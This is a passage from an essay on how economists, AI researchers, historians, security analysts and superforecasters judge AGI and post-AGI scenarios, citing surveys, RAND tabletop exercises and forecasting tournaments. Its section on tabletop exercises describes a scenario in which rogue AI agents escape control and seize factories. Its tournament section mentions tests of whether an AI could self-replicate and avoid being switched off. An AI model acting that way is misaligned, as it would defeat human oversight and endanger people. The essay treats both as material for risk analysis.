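The researchers' date for when machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than their date for every task. It should not be later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Each researcher was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so differences in background are unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps people pictured computers solving problems when asked about tasks, and nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations.

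The gap had been even larger in 2022, when the two dates were 2060 and 2164. A year later, after much progress in AI, including the release of ChatGPT, researchers moved the first date forward by 13 years and the second by 48, but the two dates were still inconsistent.

Smaller differences in wording also changed the answers. Researchers' answers implied later dates when they estimated the probability of an event within a given number of years than when they estimated the year by which it would reach a given probability. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, even though the more specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one.

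The AI specialists' errors lay outside machine learning, the subject they knew well. The phrasing of a question is therefore likely to matter when they review a scenario. Experts of the same kind may judge the same scenario differently depending on whether they are asked "Could machines do every task by 2050?" or "Could machines do every job by 2050?"

Computer scientists who answered the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress by the end of 2030 a median probability of 15% and moderate progress about 51%. They read long descriptions of each scenario, which leave less room for confusion than a phrase like "every occupation" but contain far more details that could turn out right or wrong. If AI writes prize-winning novels in 2030 but no robot can fix a sink, reasonable people will disagree about which scenario has come true.

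### Belief and competence

A survey with enough respondents and few enough refusals can establish what a profession believes and how strongly its members disagree. It can also expose some failures of reasoning. Before splitting up the variance, Karger and colleagues discarded forecasts whose parts they couldn't reconcile mathematically. For example, a forecast might give a very narrow range for overall growth but also a high chance of a scenario in which growth could be almost anything. For growth in 2030, they removed 7% of the economists' forecasts and 38% of the public's. Some of these may have been discarded only because the assumed shape of the distribution was wrong, but the economists do seem to have been more consistent than the public.

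Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and neither do long experience and well-written reasons, which McCluskey and the economists he criticises can all offer.

Karger and colleagues hope to learn over time which groups were most accurate, but the growth forecasts for 2030 won't help much. When forecasters weren't asked to assume a particular scenario, the median forecast was 2.5% for economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, and 2.4% for the public. If growth turns out to be 1% or 6%, all four medians will be wrong by almost the same amount. Individual forecasts vary more, so they can be used to compare people, though a single recession could make a pessimistic forecast accurate even if the reasoning behind it was careless.

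The conditional forecasts are the most relevant to post-AGI scenarios, but most of them will never be tested. The economists themselves estimate an 86% chance that their forecasts for the rapid scenario will go untested.

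## What historians and security analysts contribute: analogies and exercises

Historians compare an unfamiliar future with the past, and security analysts invent a crisis and watch how officials respond. Neither Karger and colleagues nor AI Impacts surveyed these professions as separate groups.

### A dispute about AI or about history?

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute over whether AGI would transform society is mostly about how history and technological change work, and much less about AI itself. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI before long and expect it to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt this for many different reasons. The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall.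 Fisher and Severini think science can't prove any of the answers to these questions.

Their best evidence comes from people who fit curves to history. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "law of acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument from computer chips and expects a technological singularity in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis replies that growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

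Past data alone can't settle this argument. On the standard S-curve, something grows at the rate

$$r\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $y$ is its present level, $L$ is its ceiling, and $r$ is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. If $r$ is 20% a year, growth still runs at 19% when $y$ has reached 5% of $L$. Early growth therefore reveals very little about the ceiling, and a forecaster has to find it some other way. Internet use can't exceed 100% of the population, but nobody knows of a similar limit on useful inventions.

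Fisher and Severini accept that some disputes are technical, such as whether AI developers will run short of resources. Sorting a few more of them gives a mixed picture:

| Dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Do larger AI models keep getting better at unfamiliar problems? | Tests of those models |
| Can text written by AI replace human text as training data? | Machine-learning experiments |
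| Does a machine that does a job well understand what it is doing? | Philosophy, if anything |
| How quickly would very capable AI spread through the economy? | Technical knowledge for part of it; law, economics and history for the rest |
| Would the owners of the machines share their income? | Politics, economics and history |

The argument about whether AGI is coming seems more technical than Fisher and Severini suggest. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI that learns from people won't outperform them. That is a prediction about AI systems, and anyone with a good test can check it. Whether machines understand anything is a philosophical question, but a labour economist reviewing the 2050 scenario can ignore it, because a firm that replaces a worker with a cheaper machine saves the same amount either way.

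Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially and that history works in much the same way over the long term. This requirement is too strong for a forecast of AGI in three years, which only requires AI to keep improving until then, but it is fair for a forecast that output will grow 20% a year for decades afterward. Their argument is therefore most useful for the period after AGI.

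They want far more philosophers of history, science and technology in these debates, along with epistemologists and political theorists, and they partly blame universities for dismissing questions about the very long run. Sarma and colleagues similarly want historians of technology and cognitive scientists to challenge the shared assumptions of today's AGI forecasters. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither group offers evidence that the newcomers would judge scenarios more accurately, and the case of Adams, an eminent historian, suggests that expertise in history does not guarantee accuracy.

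### Testing an analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May explain how officials can use historical comparisons more carefully. An official first sorts her beliefs about the situation into known, unclear and presumed. When an earlier case comes to mind, she lists how it resembles the present one and how it differs, and only then draws a lesson from it.

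One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After the virus killed a young soldier in New Jersey, American officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The virus did seem related to the one from 1918, but it had not spread beyond one army base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor who advised the government, had asked what new evidence would make officials change their minds. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about every important presumption.

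The Industrial Revolution is a popular comparison for AGI. It is even part of one definition: Sarma and colleagues report that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy originally defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For Britain's Industrial Revolution and the 2050 scenario, Neustadt and May's two lists might begin like this:

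| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Machines take over work that people spent years learning | Weavers' children found work in factories, offices and railways, but AGI could do most new jobs too |
| The owners of the machines gain first | Factory owners needed workers, so strikes could hurt them; owners of AGI might need very few |
| Laws change later than the economy does | British output grew by perhaps 1% or 2% a year, while output in the scenario grows 20% |

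People often conclude from the Industrial Revolution that new jobs replace old ones. A reviewer who presumes this can ask herself Alexander's question, which is what new evidence would change her mind. She should change it if machines can do the new jobs as well and as cheaply as people, and the scenario assumes something close to that. She would then need another reason to expect jobs, such as patients who prefer a human nurse.

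Slow lawmaking is a real similarity between the Industrial Revolution and a world after AGI, but faster growth makes it much more worrying. Parliament passed its first effective Factory Act in 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill. If output grows 1.5% a year, it increases about 2.4-fold in sixty years. At 20% a year, the same increase takes five years, the longest that a British parliament can sit. In a scenario where the law catches up at its historical pace, people could be left without wages or dividends while the economy doubles several more times.

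A reviewer who compares AGI to electricity may think first of electricity's slow adoption, as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did. She could also ask which countries gained most from new technologies. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power towards countries that spread a new technology widely through their economies, whether or not they pioneered it. This is a good objection to a scenario in which the first country with AGI automatically dominates the others. But spreading a technology used to require training many engineers, and a country with AGI might instead run more copies of it.

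Neustadt and May's method provides no way to weigh the entries, so two historians can agree on both lists and still disagree about the analogy. It would still suit a review panel, because an economist or a machine-learning researcher could correct the lists one entry at a time, which is harder to do with a general remark that AGI will be like the Industrial Revolution.

### What an exercise tests

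In a wargame, teams play rival governments. The Hoover Institution describes the first Sigma game of 1964, in which one team represented the United States and South Vietnam, a second represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third represented China. The teams received an opening scenario and responded with military and political moves. A control team of experts then assessed the moves, updated the scenario and began another round.

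A wargame tests a plan against opponents who are trying to defeat it, but the result also depends on the control team's beliefs about what each move would achieve. Experts on Vietnam could base those beliefs on earlier wars, but the control team for a game set in 2050 would lack direct expertise, like any other reviewer of a post-AGI scenario.

Tabletop exercises are often simpler, with one group talking through a crisis and no opposing team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of such an exercise, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president. In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the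 second half, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, all 11 participants had government experience, while in another, 9 of the 12 were junior analysts.

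In every run, the participants' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work with it at the same time, so participants asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would work whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

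This is useful to an American official, but the designers had already decided most of what a reviewer of a post-AGI scenario would want to question. They decided that AI agents could escape human control and seize factories, and they wrote the second half of the exercise before hearing any advice from the first half. They also set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead and told participants to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise barely changed, so nobody had to think about wages, property or voting in a transformed society.

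A second RAND report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity would consider giving up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed partly because of definitions and prior views, so experience in government doesn't seem to prevent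 this kind of disagreement.

RAND's Rich Girven writes that the goal of these exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same method with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar focus on preparedness when considering AGI forecasts. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be terrible. A security analyst on a review panel may therefore give a scenario a high mark because governments should prepare for it, even if she considers it unlikely. An organiser who wants to know both how likely a scenario is and whether governments should prepare for it has to ask two separate questions.

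Four runs are also too few to show how often a group would choose a particular response. Even if groups like these recommended military action half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four did.

However, a single run can expose a flaw in a scenario. An organiser might adapt the 2050 scenario and ask some players, acting as owners of the machines, to try to avoid paying dividends. If one of them finds a legal way to move the profits abroad, the author has a problem to fix, even if every other player missed it. Failure to find a way in two hours would be only weak evidence that none exists.

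### How well security analysts judge

Intelligence analysts also make forecasts that researchers can check. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts' probability was on the correct side of 50%.

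Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the probability would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were underconfident, especially about harder and more important questions. Replacing their 75% forecasts with 90%, their 90% forecasts with 100%, and so on reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because Mandel and Barnes chose it using the same forecasts. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found good calibration and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

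Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Those answers have a Brier score of about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer.

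Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The Canadian analysts wrote about the Middle East for a living, and policy makers were going to read their reports. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and he treats their answers as a measure of intuition. A contest judge who quickly scores dozens of scenarios is more like Friedman's officials, while a reviewer who spends weeks on one report in her own field is more like the Canadian analysts.

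Neither study tested forecasts reaching anywhere near 2050. The Canadian forecasts looked about a year ahead at most, and most of Friedman's questions were about current facts. Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts for the next six months and those for six months to about a year, but that is little evidence of how accurate a forecast would be 24 years ahead. Even within a year, about a fifth of the analysts' numerical forecasts described events too vaguely to determine clearly whether they had happened.

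Still, organisers can use some of Friedman's findings. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points. The error was 33 points for statements they gave a 90% chance.

To check for the same bias, an organiser could ask half the reviewers how likely it is that most people will live on dividends in 2050, and the other half how likely it is that they won't. If the two averages add up to much more than 100%, reviewers are probably too ready to believe whatever statement they are given.

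### When the disciplines meet

In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on what a stable civilisation after AGI might look like. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists 13 talks but names the departments of only two speakers, one in political science and one in law. Some of the other speakers, including Carlsmith and Yelizarova, had appeared in earlier reviews and contests.

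The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe on the history of technological competition, arguing that such competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, responded using evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive among competitors over time. He argued that a stable outcome can preserve citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

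MacInnes and Patell could both be right, since what has happened in some rivalries need not happen in all of them. A reviewer would have to check whether a given scenario meets Patell's conditions. The Future of Life Institute's world of 2045 has three great powers and several rising ones, so Patell's two-state example doesn't cover it.

A historian could also test Patell's argument on past rivalries between two powers. The Cold War is an obvious candidate, because many Western welfare states grew during it. But those states still needed their citizens as workers and soldiers, which may be the real reason they looked after them. Checking this would take much longer than Patell's six-minute workshop talk allowed.

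Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasting needs more of this organised disagreement, in which experts say whether they differ about facts, theories or values. They also want forecasters to ask how an outcome would change under different policies. A government told only that the chance of mass poverty after AGI is 20% doesn't know whether taxing the machines' owners would reduce it to 5% or only to 19%. MacInnes and Patell had begun to discuss causes, and a panel could have asked each for such estimates.

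Duvenaud thought the historical parallels were useful because the main forces that shape the future are at least partly understood. But he wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. In his view, "speculation by experts is undersupplied, maybe because it looks relatively amateurish". That seems a likely reason specialists avoid post-AGI scenarios. A historian who publishes a guess about 2050 may look foolish to colleagues now and can't be proved right for decades. Organisers could make it easier for specialists to speculate by letting reviewers stay anonymous, as two of Carlsmith's did.

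## Forecasts that have been scored, and what they say about long-range judgement

Psychologists began recording experts' predictions early enough to have scored some that looked 25 years ahead. Philip Tetlock started the best-known project in the 1980s and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions, both inside and outside their fields.

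*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Jason Collins, describes how Tetlock scored experts' forecasts. An expert divided ten points between three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If three outcomes are equally common, someone who always gives each of them a third is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

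The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat a baseline that gave every outcome a 33% chance. They were hardly more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields were. They did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple rule that the recent past will continue, and much worse than statistical models. Bryan Caplan thinks the 33% baseline made them look worse than they deserved, because Tetlock had already left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Leaving those answers out didn't improve the simple rule's score, so losing to that rule is the more serious failure.

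Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ones and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes cancelled out. Averaging the forecasts of a panel of hedgehogs can therefore still give a decent result if they don't all have the same big idea.

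Tetlock also tested how detailed scenarios affect experts' probabilities. When he asked only whether Canada would break up, the answers added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into scenarios with different election results, referendums and recessions, the total rose to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. Foxes may have found it too easy to imagine how each scenario could happen. Adjusting the foxes' probabilities to add up to 100% left them no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

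Carlsmith's reviewers tended to arrive at lower probabilities when they split one story into steps that all had to happen, while Tetlock's experts arrived at higher ones when they split a question into rival stories, only one of which could come true. An organiser who sends out five vivid scenarios of 2050 should expect reviewers to give them too much probability in total.

### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

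The main forecasts in Tetlock's project looked one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the project had no data on longer forecasts, so it never showed that they were futile. Other records of long-range forecasts are scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

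In one small exception, Tetlock asked some participants in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues' follow-up, compared specialists with generalists using the area under the curve, a measure of discrimination. On nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired the bomb than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On average, the specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of acquiring the bomb within 25 years, while the generalists gave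 them 51% to 54%. The generalists were also more worried than the specialists about Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which never built a bomb.

On borders, specialists had no clear advantage, and everyone's scores fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, from 0.86 over five years to 0.75 over 25. The political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggested explanation is that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Specialists know which materials, engineers and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for reasons that differ from place to place.

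This is the best evidence that specialist knowledge can last for decades. Some of the nuclear forecasts date from before the collapse of the Soviet Union, which greatly changed the world the specialists knew. But the study was small, and Tetlock deliberately picked things that rarely change, whereas nearly everything has changed in the 2050 scenario. A claim such as "most people live on dividends" also seems more like a forecast about border changes than one about nuclear proliferation, since a country could get there through a tax, a revolution, a sovereign fund or a stock market boom.

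The specialists were also a little lucky. On average, they gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power by 2022, and it did not become one. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an Iranian bomb alone would not have erased the specialists' advantage, but that the advantage would have vanished quickly if Iran's bomb had led other countries in the region to build their own.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

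From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people to forecast unprecedented events, including human extinction. Bridget Williams and FRI count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

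*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a tournament that rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts and award prizes, so it also tried bonuses for people who argued persuasively and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

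*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe by then that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although FRI was paying them to persuade each other.

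Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. That fits their explanation, but people who honestly believed the danger would come from much better AI than anyone had in 2022 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

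Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. They said their dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous, replies could take more than a week, and many of the notes seemed hasty. Some wanted to talk on the phone.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction.

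Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend on the format of the answer. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice or firmer views. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the sixfold gap between 6% and 1%.

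### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with only 22 people and one topic. Eleven were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts worried about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The participants had video calls this time, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

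The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release. The follow-up therefore weakens the explanation that the tournament failed because its participants hadn't understood each other.

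Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger explained why the change was so small. The sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%.

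More surprisingly, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included a collapse in population or wellbeing. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so the two groups would judge the timing of a scenario in which machines run the world in 2050 very differently.

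Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and no forecast that resolves by 2030 will show which one applies.

### The first scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes four about AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each group had given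 to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more on every question.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

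Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But as in Tetlock's first project, individuals failed to beat simple rules, in this case assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

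FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to identify the better forecasters, which could hide a real connection. For now, a reviewer who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity and one who thinks the idea is absurd can't settle their disagreement by comparing scores.

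### The record up to October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of later progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

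Todd isn't neutral, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he is open about his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, while most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

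Other forecasts also underestimated the pace of change. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours. It could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

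Specialists also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

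*AI 2027* did unusually well for such an aggressive scenario. It underestimated revenue, with its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On most other measures it was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at 65% of the scenario's pace, so events it placed ten months ahead would take about 15. In July they revised the estimate to about 75%.

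### Knowledge or optimism?

One explanation for these results is that domain knowledge helps more than general forecasting skill when a field starts to move unusually fast. Superforecasters often start from how rarely things change, which worked well on many of the tournament's questions but badly on AI. A machine-learning researcher may know which new methods work, and therefore which trend to extend. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

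Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers had apparently learned from the first year's results, which is how expertise develops in the regular environments that Kahneman and Klein describe.

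The other explanation is that the experts were already optimistic and happened to be forecasting a period of rapid progress. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, and that made them less accurate there. People who work on a technology, or choose to study it, may tend to believe in it. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress in any year, so being nearly right for 18 months is weak evidence of good judgement.

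The four AI questions also provide less evidence than four independent tests would, since faster-than-expected progress in language models largely explains all four results. If they amount to one test, the actual results are only 2 to 4 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. Treating the questions as independent and multiplying each group's probabilities would give a ratio of about 65.

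Neither optimism nor knowledge can fully explain these results, because most of these experts were not optimistic enough, and over a thousand AI researchers were off by decades in their forecasts for mathematics. Steinhardt's experiment is the better guide because it shows a group improving with feedback. It supports giving machine-learning researchers more weight on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. A slowdown would be a harder test, because researchers who understand their field should lower their forecasts before outsiders do, while those who are merely optimistic would keep predicting rapid progress.

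### From capabilities to society

Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output and employment by now, though the same people's forecasts for mathematics were far too low. They may have been right about the economy for a poor reason, which is that they expected AI to be weak. But anyone who had correctly predicted 94% on FrontierMath and inferred that millions of jobs would be gone by September 2026 would have been wrong about the jobs. Revenue of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output.

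Benchmarks are also unusually easy to learn from, because everyone agrees on the score, new results arrive every few months, and the people who build the systems know a lot about what drives the results. Getting good at predicting benchmarks gives a forecaster no practice at predicting whether voters would tax the owners of AI systems.

The two groups in FRI's follow-up gave almost the same probability of very capable AI by 2100, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. If such AI arrives, both groups will have forecast it about equally well, so scoring those forecasts would do little to settle their disagreement about catastrophe. That disagreement came from different views on what goals the systems would have, how people would respond and how long everything would take. Much of the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2050 likewise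 reflected disagreement about AI's effects more than its arrival.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is about the share of adults in rich countries who have or want jobs, and it will give a first, limited test of the forecasts about society. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again score better, although people may still disagree with him about whether it is AGI.

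## Earlier panels asked to judge distant societies

Tetlock's longest forecasts covered 25 years. Around 1990, the US government wanted expert judgements about the next 10,000.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a repository for radioactive waste from American defence work, in a bed of salt about 655 metres underground. Federal rules required an estimate of how much radioactive material might escape over 10,000 years. Earlier calculations suggested that none would leave the site for 50,000 years if people left it alone. The main danger was that people who no longer knew about the waste would drill or dig into it. No experiment could measure how likely that was, so Sandia National Laboratories, which was doing the analysis, convened a panel.

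### Sixteen experts in four teams

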